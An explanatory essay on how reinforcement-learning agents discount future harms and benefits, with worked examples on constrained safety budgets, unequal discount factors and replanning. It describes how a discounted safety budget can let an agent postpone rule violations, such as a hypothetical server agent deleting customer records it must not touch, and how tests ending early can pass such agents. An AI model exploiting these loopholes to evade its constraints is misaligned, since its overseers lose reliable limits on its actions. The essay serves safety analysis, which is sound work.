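# Should an AI agent discount future harms differently from future benefits?

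## What does it mean for an agent to discount a harm?

Discounting an outcome means giving it less weight because it comes later. Economists do this when they weigh a cost today against a benefit thirty years from now, and designers of planning agents do it when they specify what an agent should maximise. If the agent's actions can cause harm as well as good, the designer must also decide whether to discount future harms at the same rate as future benefits.

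Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers has to install an upgrade tonight, and the work goes faster if it switches off the routine that clears old log files. This causes no immediate problem, but the log files pile up. After 200 steps (a little over eight days, if a step is an hour), the disk is full, the customer database stops and the company loses an afternoon's orders. Suppose also that the time saved tonight is a benefit of 20 and the outage is a harm of 100, in the same units. An agent that counts both in full leaves the routine on, but one that discounts the outage to less than 20 switches it off.

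### The discounted sum

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions, models such a case as a Markov decision process. At each step, the servers are in a state that consists of their load, free disk space and running routines. The agent picks an action, the servers move to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress toward its goal. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

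An agent's state has to contain whatever is needed to predict what comes next. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that observes user demand but not battery level, and so cannot make good decisions about charging. Similarly, a server agent whose state leaves out free disk space cannot foresee an outage caused by a full disk, whatever discount factor it uses.

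The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

```
return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + ...
```

With a discount factor γ of 0, an agent counts only the immediate reward, and with a γ of 1 it counts every reward in full, however late. Economists usually use a discount rate ρ instead. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic research, gives the conversion as γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 1 per cent is a factor of about 0.99. The effect of either number depends on the length of a time step. An economist who discounts at 1 per cent a year gives an outcome a year away about 99 per cent of its full weight, while an agent with a factor of 0.99 per hour gives it less than one part in 10³⁸.

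In the server example, the outage is 200 steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the agent values the harm at 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13.4, which is less than the 20 it gains tonight by switching the routine off, so it does. With γ = 0.999, it values the harm at 81.9 and leaves the routine running. The agent's choice changes at γ ≈ 0.992.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough guide to how far ahead an agent looks. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on how far ahead a learning agent should plan, also uses it. The effective horizon is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

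| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Harm of 100, 10 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead | 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 13.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.0 | 81.9 | 36.8 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 90.5 |

Outcomes beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of general-purpose agents, defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share of the weight. For a share of 1 per cent, that is 459 steps at γ = 0.99. The outage at step 200 is past the 100-step horizon and still has some influence on the agent's choice, but too little.

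As an agent looks further ahead, its choice can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or follow a path with rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor, and this exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10. Above it, the loss counts almost as much as the gain. In between, the agent takes the gain and underrates the harm that comes one step later.

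### Reward, cost and the safety budget

So far the outage has been a negative reward, which amounts to putting a price on it. Bista warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Much research on safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps harm in a separate signal, the cost, and puts a ceiling on it. The resulting model is the constrained decision process (in full, a constrained Markov decision process):

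```
maximise     E[ Σ (γ_r)^t · r_t ]
subject to   E[ Σ (γ_c)^t · c_t ] ≤ d
```

Here t counts steps, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over random outcomes. The reward factor γ_r discounts benefits, and the cost factor γ_c discounts harms. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average discounted reward among those that keep the average discounted cost within the safety budget d.

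Because the constraint limits the average cost, a one-in-ten chance of an outage that costs 100 uses as much of the budget as a certain cost of 10 at the same step. Engineers who run online services use a similar limit called an error budget, the amount of failure a service may accumulate before the team freezes new releases. Gan and Mandal (2026) use this example in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* to show a weakness of the standard model. Engineers monitor an error budget continuously, whereas the constraint above applies only to the expected total calculated from the starting state. Low costs early on can therefore offset high costs later, and many harmless runs can offset a disastrous one in the average.

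The model doesn't require γ_r and γ_c to be equal. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the constraint by a cost function, a discount factor for safety and a threshold, and list the discount factor for reward separately. An earlier paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, proves that an optimal policy exists when the objective and the constraints each have a different factor, as long as some policy satisfies the constraints. Feinberg and Shwartz give a reason for using different factors in *Mixed Criteria*, a handbook chapter on such problems. One component of a problem may lose value at the rate of interest and another at the rate at which computers get cheaper, and these rates need not be equal.

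Common practice is still to discount rewards and costs by the same factor. Bista's chapter on safe reinforcement learning uses one γ for the reward and every cost. Gan and Mandal also use a single factor, as does *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026). Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, discounts the objective and the constraint by the same factor in a problem close to the server case, where a factory owner decides each period whether to repair a machine.

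Convenience explains a good part of this. Wachi and colleagues point out that when the two factors are equal, the discounted reward and the discounted cost combine into one sum. A designer can then train the agent on reward minus λ times cost with an ordinary algorithm, raising the multiplier λ while the agent exceeds its cost limit and lowering it when the agent is well below the limit. This is called the Lagrangian method. With unequal factors, the two sums no longer combine so simply.

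Reinforcement learning researchers in general also adopted the single fixed discount factor for practical reasons. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nobody had established that it suits general-purpose use, for instance as a model of human preferences. Economists' standard model, discounted utility, likewise applies one rate to every kind of good, yet Frederick and colleagues report many experiments in which people discount gains more steeply than losses. In one, the economist Richard Thaler asked people what they would pay to put off a traffic fine. The answers implied much lower discount rates than answers to comparable questions about winning money. In many such studies, a substantial share of the subjects preferred to take a loss immediately.

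People's discounting habits make it hard to treat a single rate as the obvious starting point, though they don't determine how an agent ought to discount. The computational reasons for using equal discount factors are also irrelevant to how much a late harm matters.

### Date, probability and weight

An agent may count the outage as 13.4 instead of 100 for very different reasons, which are easy to confuse because they lead to the same number.

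The agent may give the outage less weight because it is 200 steps away, even though it is certain to happen. The weight rises as the outage gets closer, to 36.6 at 100 steps away and 90.4 at ten. If the delay is the agent's only reason for discounting the outage, this is pure time preference.

The agent may instead discount the outage for its probability, because it estimates a 13.4 per cent chance that the disk will fill. Bringing the date forward then doesn't change how much the outage counts, but new information about the probability can change it a lot. If the agent learns that the disk is sure to fill, the outage counts as 100, however far off it is.

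Or the designer may have given harms a lower weight at every date, multiplying each cost by 0.134. An outage tonight then counts as 13.4 too. This weight is an exchange rate between harm and benefit that does not depend on time. It makes the agent careless about harm in general, and raising the agent's discount factor to 1 would not change that.

Frederick and colleagues draw part of this distinction by using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and reserving "time preference" for the preference for having utility sooner. Writers on reinforcement learning often do not separate the two. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) justifies discounting on the grounds that later outcomes are more uncertain.

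That justification rests on an exact result. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), which traces the result to a 1970 book, shows that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting in a process that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. A factor of 0.99 thus corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and 13.4 per cent is the chance that the process is still running at step 200.

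This reading is natural for rewards that stop when the agent stops. It fits the outage badly, because a full disk brings down the database even if someone has already shut the agent down. A designer who chooses γ to reflect uncertainty about the outage also risks counting that uncertainty twice, once in the model's probabilities and again in γ. If the model of the servers already gives the outage a probability of one half, the expected harm is 50, and discounting at 0.99 over 200 steps reduces it to 6.7.

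### Postponed violations and delayed harms

A cost can occur at step 200 in two ways. In the server example, the agent acts tonight and the damage appears later, so the outage is a delayed harm. Now suppose the agent could free disk space by deleting customer records it must not touch, and it plans to delete them at step 200 instead of tonight. This is a postponed violation, because the act itself lies in the future and the harm follows it immediately. If both cost 100, both enter tonight's sum as 13.4 at a cost factor of 0.99.

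They differ because the postponed violation is only a plan until step 200. Before then, the company may find out and prevent it, or the agent may make a new plan that drops the deletion or postpones it again. Discounting can give the agent a reason to keep postponing the violation indefinitely. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that must reach a target and can do so only through an action that has a cost. Each step of waiting reduces how much that action adds to the discounted sum, so no best policy exists, because for any policy that eventually reaches the target, another that waits longer has a lower sum. A safety budget can similarly encourage delay.

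With a delayed harm, the decisive act is over before any damage appears. If the agent makes a new plan at step 100, the routine is already off and the disk is half full. The agent can then only repair the damage, and only if it is still running and still has access. A test that ends at step 150 records no harm in either case, although in the outage case the test period includes the act that causes the harm.

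Whether a harm is discounted also depends on when the agent is penalized for it. A designer who can predict the outage can apply the full penalty of 100 when the agent switches the routine off. Because that happens tonight, the penalty isn't discounted, even though the outage comes later. This doesn't help with the deletion planned for step 200, which is still discounted because the act happens as late as the harm.

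A deployed language model has no explicit discount factor. The γ used in its training reveals little about its time preference, because developers typically set it to 1 and often give a single reward at the end of an episode, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) both report. Researchers must therefore infer the model's time preference from its training and behaviour. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, has a model choose between options that differ in reward and delay, then fits a discount function to the choices.

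## When does a discounted safety budget reward putting violations off?

In the standard constrained decision process, reward and cost share one discount factor. Delaying a violation uses less of the safety budget but shrinks the reward from it by the same proportion, so discounting alone gives the agent no reason to wait. Waiting benefits the agent if violations bring more reward later, and sometimes if an early violation would exceed the budget.

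### How an unspent budget grows

Take a factor γ of 0.99, a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of 1. A violation at step t adds 0.99^t to the discounted total, so the budget covers very different amounts of harm at different dates:

```
one violation at step 0:         1
one violation at step 100:       0.99^100 = 0.366
                                 the budget covers 1/0.366 = 2.73 of them
a violation at every step
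from step T on, for ever:        0.99^T + 0.99^(T+1) + ... = 0.99^T / (1 − 0.99)
                                 = 100 · 0.99^T
this is at most 1 when           0.99^T ≤ 0.01, first true at T = 459
```

The constraint limits the average cost, so 2.73 violations can mean two certain violations and a 73 per cent chance of a third. A budget of 1 is 1 per cent of the total weight of 100, so step 459 is also the strict horizon for a 1 per cent share.

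An agent that commits a violation at every step from step 459 onward therefore satisfies the constraint, although its undiscounted number of violations grows without limit. In a run of 1,000 steps, it commits 541 violations, while an agent that uses the same budget at step 0 commits one.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, derive a rule for tracking what is left. They subtract the discounted costs so far from the budget d, then divide by γ^t, so that a violation at the current step again has a price of 1. If z_t is the resulting balance and c_t the cost at step t, then

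```
z_0 = d
z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t) / γ
```

The balance behaves like a bank account that earns 1.01 per cent interest per step. If the agent spends nothing, a balance of 1 grows to 2.73 by step 100, 7.46 by step 200 and 100.8 by step 459. At a balance of 100, the agent can commit one violation per step indefinitely because the interest replaces what each violation uses, since (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100. Wachi and colleagues prove that, as long as costs are never negative, keeping the discounted total within the budget is equivalent to never spending more than the current balance.

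### When waiting pays

Suppose each violation brings the agent a gain of 5. At step t, the gain is worth 5 × 0.99^t and the violation uses 0.99^t of the budget, so the agent gets 5 per unit of budget at every date. One violation at step 0 is worth 5. So are 2.73 violations at step 100. Violating at every step from 459 on is worth 4.96, and the small shortfall arises only because that plan leaves a little of the budget unspent. The agent is indifferent about timing. (This depends on the two factors being equal, since otherwise the powers of γ do not cancel.)

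Even a very slow rise in the gain ends this indifference and makes waiting better, because discounting cancels out. If the gain has risen to 6 by step 459 and stays there, the late plan is worth 5.95, which is more than violating at once. In the server example, the customer database might grow, so that deleting records later frees more disk space. The choice depends on the gain per unit of harm, so if the harm from deleting records grows just as fast, the agent is indifferent again. If the gain per unit of harm keeps rising toward a limit that it never reaches, the agent can always improve its plan by waiting longer, so there is no best date for the violation.

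The agent may also have no use for a violation until late. The server agent has little reason to delete records while the disk is half empty. When the disk fills at step 200, the balance has grown to 7.46, and a designer who meant to tolerate one violation has authorised seven. The limit is loosest just when violations become useful, even though the agent didn't delay them because of the discount. An agent that foresees this also has a reason to pass up less valuable violations early and save its budget.

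Some violations are too large for the budget at first. Deleting the records counts as 100 against a budget of 20, so the agent cannot plan to do it for certain tonight. From step 161 on it can, because the deletion then counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁶¹, or 19.8. Under the usual constraint on the average, the agent does not have to wait, since it can delete the records tonight with a probability of 20 per cent and get about the same expected gain. Sootla and colleagues require the limit to hold in every run, which rules out this gamble. Combining their rule with a factor below 1 creates an incentive to delay that the usual constraint lacks, because the agent can then get the gain only by waiting. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the cost factor to 1, so the balance never grew.

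### What happens when the agent replans

The growing balance applies to an agent that commits to one plan, or to one that replans but carries its balance over from step to step. A designer might instead give the agent a fresh budget of 1 each time it replans. The agent can then commit a violation now, plan never to commit another, and make the same plan at the next step. Every plan satisfies the constraint, but the agent commits a violation at every step from the start, and the discounted total of its violations is 100 times the budget.

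If the gains from violating keep rising, an agent with a refilled budget instead prefers at every step to postpone its violations. It commits none until the gains stop rising, and then it can start violating at every step.

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, carry the safety budget over from one step to the next. Their controller steers a system subject to random disturbances and replans at every step. Its constraint limits the discounted sum of the probabilities that the system leaves its safe range. After each step, the controller computes a new limit from its previous plan and the disturbance just measured. Yan and colleagues prove that γ times the expected new limit is at most the old limit minus a term that covers the current risk. This is the growing-budget rule with an inequality instead of an equality,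 and they use it to prove that the whole run satisfies the original constraint. They also note that the limit can rise over time, and they expect it to rise quickly at first when γ is close to 0.

### Turning a tolerated frequency into a budget

People who specify safety limits usually think in frequencies, such as "at most one step in ten may be dangerous". Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, show how to convert such a limit into a discounted budget. They assume that dangerous steps are spread evenly, so that each step has an expected cost equal to the tolerated frequency d_rate. Over a long run, the discounted sum is

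```
d ≈ d_rate / (1 − γ) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10
```

They used this budget for simulated robots that moved around an arena with obstacles. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and both discount factors were 0.99.

In 1,000 steps, a frequency of 10 per cent means 100 dangerous steps. If the violations aren't spread evenly, the same budget of 10 can allow far fewer or far more:

| When the agent violates | Violations in 1,000 steps | Budget used |
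|---|---|---|
| At every step from the start, until the budget is nearly gone | 10 | 9.6 |
| At one step in ten throughout | 100 | about 10 |
| At every step from step 230 on | 770 | 9.9 |

The conversion is therefore reliable only if something other than the budget keeps violations evenly spread over time. The layout probably does this in an arena with obstacles everywhere. An even spread is a poor assumption for an agent that gains access, resources or opportunities as it goes along.

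Ma and colleagues also impose the limit more strictly than usual. The standard constraint averages over starting states, but theirs must hold from every starting state where some policy can meet it. If states the agent reaches later also count as starting states, this rules out the last plan in the table, because its discounted cost measured from step 230 is close to 100.

In testing, they measured the undiscounted frequency of dangerous actions. Their agent took such actions at 6.4 per cent of steps in one task and 6.1 per cent in the other, and exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, respectively. An agent trained with a standard Lagrangian method exceeded it in 52 and 69. It is unclear from these figures whether the violations came early or late, and the standard method may have exceeded the limit more often just because its constraint holds only on average.

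### Warnings about discounted costs

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) has a section on "the dangers of discounting". Its example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0, has to reach 5 and can move one position left or right at each step. A step from position x has a cost of x + 1, so walking straight to the goal has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If the robot tries to move left from position 0, it stays there at a cost of 1, and it can repeat this forever.

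Without discounting, staying put has an infinite cost, so the robot walks to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put forever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the walk costs 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.92 + 3.28 = 11.4, so the robot never leaves. It walks to the goal only if the factor is above about 0.916.

The robot in this example minimises cost and has no safety budget, but discounting creates the same weakness. It gives a harm that never ends a finite total cost of 1/(1 − γ), so the endless harm becomes acceptable whenever the safety budget, or the one-off cost of avoiding the harm, exceeds that total. Georgiev and colleagues accept discounting in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but argue that in robotics it departs dangerously from the true cost, meaning physical quantities such as time and energy. They concede that a carefully chosen discount factor can avoid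 the problem, and mention average cost per step as an alternative objective.

Yan and colleagues prove that their controller converges over time to the one that would be optimal with no safety constraint. They say this is to be expected, since the discounted constraint doesn't account for what happens in the long run, but a safety engineer might also take it as a warning.

In Yan and colleagues' numerical example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 3.5. The system could leave its safe range with certainty at every step from step 10 on and still meet the constraint, because 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9) is 3.49. In 1,000 simulated runs, the discounted sum was about 0.83, roughly a quarter of the budget. Leaving the safe range late would not have helped the system meet its objective, which was to stay near a target inside that range. Each run lasted 100 steps, and Yan and colleagues note that a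 longer simulation would barely change the estimate. That is correct for the discounted sum, but it also means that a test of a discounted constraint can pass a system whose violations begin after the test ends.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies humanoid and aerial robots, measures how much discounting can weaken a safety guarantee. A robot's designer wants the probability of an unsafe run of T steps to be no more than a small value δ, and trains the robot with a limit on its total penalty for safety violations, discounted by a factor γ per step. If γ is 1, meeting the limit guarantees the required safety. If γ is lower, the probability of an unsafe run can exceed δ by an amount that grows with δ, T and 1 − γ.

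The paper's correction amounts to shrinking the budget from δ to δ·γ^T, as if every violation came at the last step. At γ = 0.99, the budget becomes about 100 times smaller for a run of T = 459 steps and about 23,000 times smaller for 1,000 steps. The guarantee then holds even if all the robot's violations come at the end, but an early violation uses far more of the budget than the designer intended.

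### Why designers discount costs anyway

The main defence of discounting is that it makes the problem solvable. Many algorithms learn the long-run cost of a state by repeatedly updating an estimate. Each update adds the immediate cost to γ times the current estimate for the next state. Multiplying by γ gives late violations less weight, but it also shrinks the error in the estimate to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99, 459 updates reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size. At γ = 1, the error may not shrink at all, and the true total may be infinite.

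Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that with one shared discount factor below 1, the agent can ignore its history and the date, because some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any other. For small problems, the designer can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear limits. For larger ones, they give a version of the Lagrangian method and prove an error bound proportional to log(T)/√T, where T here is the number of iterations. Going from 100 iterations to 10,000 therefore cuts the bound to a fifth.

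Discounting is harmless for some safety questions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a system can reach a known safe region before it fails. It assigns a value of β^τ to arriving safely at step τ, where β is the discount factor, and proves that the resulting equation has exactly one bounded solution. A late arrival has a small value, but it is still above zero, so discounting doesn't change which states count as able to reach safety. Discounting can change whether a system meets a safety budget, because the budget compares the size of a discounted sum with a limit.

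*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that errors in a learned model matter less when the agent plans over a shorter horizon and discounts more, though it calls this argument heuristic. But its formal result favors discounting less, because the discounted constraint is a conservative substitute for the intended limit on risk only if the discount factor is high enough and the horizon is short enough.

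The convergence argument is weaker for tasks with a fixed end, where even an undiscounted total is finite. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) computes the states from which a system can stay safe. It notes that standard learning methods for this problem need a discount factor below 1 to converge, but its own method, which works backward over a bounded number of steps, does not. It still offers discounting as an option because earlier and denser feedback can help the system learn to reach its goal.

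Discounting does not always make learning easier, either. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained agents on a set of simulated safety tasks that limit undiscounted cost to 25 per episode. The agents observed a running balance of the budget. A version that updated the balance by the growing-budget rule, dividing by γ at every step, performed substantially worse than every other version tried, including the one with an undiscounted balance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that the division magnifies early costs exponentially, so the agent has to learn what to do over a much wider range of balances. They kept discounting in the agent's estimates of future reward and cost, and removed it only from the record of costs already incurred.

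## What does an agent do when harms and benefits have different discount factors?

When an agent discounts harms and benefits by different factors, its plan weighs a violation's benefit against its immediate harm differently depending on the violation's date. With equal factors, this trade-off is the same at every date. An agent with unequal factors may plan to break a rule three times and never again, or to obey it twice and then break it forever. Whether it carries out such a plan depends on whether it replans.

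### How the exchange rate drifts

Suppose the designer puts a price on harm, so that the agent maximises its discounted reward minus its discounted cost, with both in the same units. A violation at step t brings a benefit b and immediately does a harm h. In a plan made at step 0, the violation is worth committing if

```
(γ_r)^t · b  >  (γ_c)^t · h
or, rearranged,
(γ_r / γ_c)^t  >  h / b
```

The left side of the last line is an exchange rate, the amount of harm at step t that one unit of benefit at step t outweighs. It starts at 1. If the agent discounts harm less than benefit, the rate falls toward zero, so smaller and smaller harms are enough to rule out the violation. The rate grows without limit if the agent discounts harm more than benefit. Even with factors as close as 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, the rate halves about every 77 steps.

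Take an agent with γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99 that can commit a violation at every step, each with a gain of 1 and a harm of 0.8. At step 0, it values the next few violations as follows:

```
step 0:   1      − 0.8    =   0.2
step 1:   0.9    − 0.792  =   0.108
step 2:   0.81   − 0.784  =   0.026
step 3:   0.729  − 0.776  =  −0.047
```

A committed agent violates at steps 0 to 2 and then complies forever. A replanning agent recalculates at every step, treating the current step as step 0, so it always finds a net gain of 0.2 from violating now. It therefore violates at every step, although it always plans to stop soon. Discounted from the original step 0, the committed agent's plan is worth 0.33 and violating at every step is worth 10 − 80 = −70.

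Now swap the factors, so that γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9, and raise the harm to 1.2:

```
step 0:   1      − 1.2    =  −0.2
step 1:   0.99   − 1.08   =  −0.09
step 2:   0.980  − 0.972  =   0.008
step 3:   0.970  − 0.875  =   0.095
```

A committed agent complies at steps 0 and 1 and then violates at every step forever. A heavier penalty only delays this. If the harm were 1.2 million instead of 1.2, the committed agent would start violating at step 147. A replanning agent never violates, because the first attractive date is always two steps away. (Health economists know a similar endless wait as the postponement paradox.)

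The steep discounting of harm doesn't cause this good behaviour. When the harm comes in the same step as the gain and the choice leaves later options unchanged, a replanning agent compares the undiscounted gain with the undiscounted harm. It violates when the harm is 0.8 and complies when the harm is 1.2, whatever its discount factors are. The factors affect only its plans for later, which it doesn't carry out.

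A low discount factor for harms can lead an agent to accept a large delayed harm for a small immediate gain. Suppose an act brings a gain of 1 now and a harm of 10 after 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 for harms, the harm counts as 0.49 and the agent accepts it. With a factor of 0.999, the harm counts as 7.4 and the agent refuses. Replanning doesn't help, because if the same opportunity comes up at the next step, the harm is again 300 steps away and the agent makes the same choice. By step 200, the harm from the original act counts as 3.7 at the 0.99 factor. The agent would then accept a loss of 3 to undo the act, but it may no longer be able to.

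The replanning agent with γ_c = 0.9, which never committed a violation in the example above, does worst here. It would refuse a gain of 1 only if the harm 300 steps later were more than 50 trillion.

### Which factor wins in the long run

In these examples, the agent's choice at one step doesn't affect its options at the next. Most real choices do affect later options, and the exchange rate alone isn't enough to determine the best one. But Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that a similar pattern holds for any model with finitely many states and actions in which the agent maximises a sum of totals with different discount factors. From some finite step on, every action the agent takes under an optimal policy must also be optimal for the most slowly discounted total alone.

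If the agent discounts harm more slowly than benefit, it ends up minimising harm, and benefit matters only for choosing between equally harmful actions. If it discounts benefit more slowly, it ends up maximising benefit, and harm matters only when actions are equally beneficial. For a related reason, economists find that the lowest of several possible discount rates dominates in the far future.

Carmon (2007) outlines the proof in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. Suppose harms are discounted more slowly than benefits. In each state, some actions limit harm best, and all others add harm. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the smallest amount they can add is greater than zero.

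Dividing everything from step n onward by (γ_c)^n gives harm its full weight again. By choosing differently, the agent can then gain at most (γ_r/γ_c)^n times the gap between the best and worst possible reward totals. This bound shrinks toward zero, so at some step N it falls below the smallest mistake. From then on, no benefit can make up for even one mistake, so an optimal policy makes none.

In the example with γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, the smallest mistake is a single violation with a harm of 0.8, and the reward total can range from 0 to 10. N is 27, the first step n at which 10 × (0.9/0.99)^n is below 0.8. The agent stops violating at step 3, so N is only an upper limit on when violations stop.

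The takeover can also come very late. Carmon points out that N grows without bound as two policies approach a tie on the slowly discounted total. In the same example, a violation with a harm of 0.001 stays in the committed agent's plan through step 72. In a model with infinitely many states, mistakes can be arbitrarily small, and the takeover may never come.

The theorem also requires that the agent discount every total. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* combines a discounted total with a long-run average and finds that an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent discounts its gains at 0.9 but measures harm by the average per step over an endless run. Any finite number of violations leaves that average at zero, so the agent can always improve its plan by violating for one more step before it stops. If it never stops, the average harm is 0.8.

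With a safety budget instead of a price, the same drift determines when the agent spends the budget. Take a budget of 2, with a gain of 1 and a cost of 1 per violation:

| Reward factor | Cost factor | Best plan for a committed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Violate at steps 0 and 1, then at step 2 with a probability of 1 per cent, then never |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | Comply until step 14, violate at step 15 with a probability of 71 per cent, then violate at every step |

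Both plans in the table randomise at exactly one step, to use up the remaining budget. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that this is typical. Some optimal policy stops randomising and stops depending on the date from some step on, and before that step it needs no more extra randomised actions than there are constraints. A 1999 paper, *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors*, gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted total while keeping another, with a different discount factor, under a limit. A designer who wants unequal factors can therefore compute the best plan, at least for a small model.

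### Why the best plan depends on the date

At step 3, the agent in the first example is in the same state as at step 0, with the same options, gains and harms, but its plan requires it to violate at step 0 and comply at step 3. A rule that depends only on the current state can't produce this plan. Feinberg and Shwartz show that in some finite models, no such rule comes close to the optimum, even if it can choose actions at random.

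*Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) explains the standard solution, which is to add the step number to the state. The problem then becomes an ordinary one with a single discount factor and rewards that depend on the step number. The agent discounts everything at γ_r and multiplies each harm at step t by (γ_c/γ_r)^t. A designer who uses two different discount factors therefore makes the weight of harm relative to benefit rise or fall exponentially from the moment the agent starts.

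*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people receive identical rewards but discount them differently. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once, and each would then earn $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, and an agent manages the hotel to maximise the sum of their discounted earnings. Expanding at once is worth $13 million, and never expanding is worth $13.5 million. The best plan is to wait two years and then expand, which is worth $14.1 million.

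An agent that replans every year waits forever. An agent with no memory does best by tossing a weighted coin each year to decide, which is worth about $13.7 million. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a policy that counts steps is always sufficient, and that an algorithm can find the best one in polynomial time unless the discount factors are extremely close. Requiring a memoryless policy gives a worse result and makes the calculation harder, because deciding whether such a policy can reach a given total is NP-hard.

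### Committed, naive and sophisticated planners

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, first analysed why a person might abandon a plan without learning anything new. He imagined someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each date by how far away it is. As time passes, the distances change, so the best plan for what remains can change too. Strotz proved that the person will always stick to the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate. At a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

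An agent with two discount factors fails this test even though each factor is constant. With γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, when the agent plans at step 0, one unit of benefit at step 3 offsets about 0.75 units of harm at step 3. When the agent reaches step 3, the same benefit offsets a full unit of harm.

According to Strotz, people who don't notice such conflicts become spendthrifts. Those who do can precommit, by removing their own later options or arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

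Skalse and Abate (2025) formally define these responses for artificial agents in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A resolute policy, followed by the committed agent in the earlier examples, maximises value as judged from the start. A naive policy takes the first action of the best plan at each step, on the false assumption that the agent will follow the rest of that plan. A sophisticated policy takes the best action at each step given what the agent will actually do later.

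Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. The agent divides the value of an outcome t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a resolute agent does both. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive agent therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate prove that with a single constant discount factor, all three kinds of agent behave optimally and the distinction between them disappears.

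Applied to the two running examples, the definitions give the following behaviour:

| Kind of planner | γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99, harm 0.8 | γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9, harm 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Violates at steps 0 to 2, then never | Complies at steps 0 and 1, then always violates |
| Naive | Always violates and always plans to stop | Never violates and always plans to start |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Always violates and expects to | Never violates and expects not to |
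| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Makes violations after step 2 impossible | Locks in violations from step 2 on |

Foresight alone changes nothing here if the agent's later choices don't depend on its earlier ones. Foresight matters when the agent can limit its later choices. An agent that discounts harm slowly would accept a loss of up to 70 at step 0 to make itself unable to violate after step 2, for instance by giving up its access rights.

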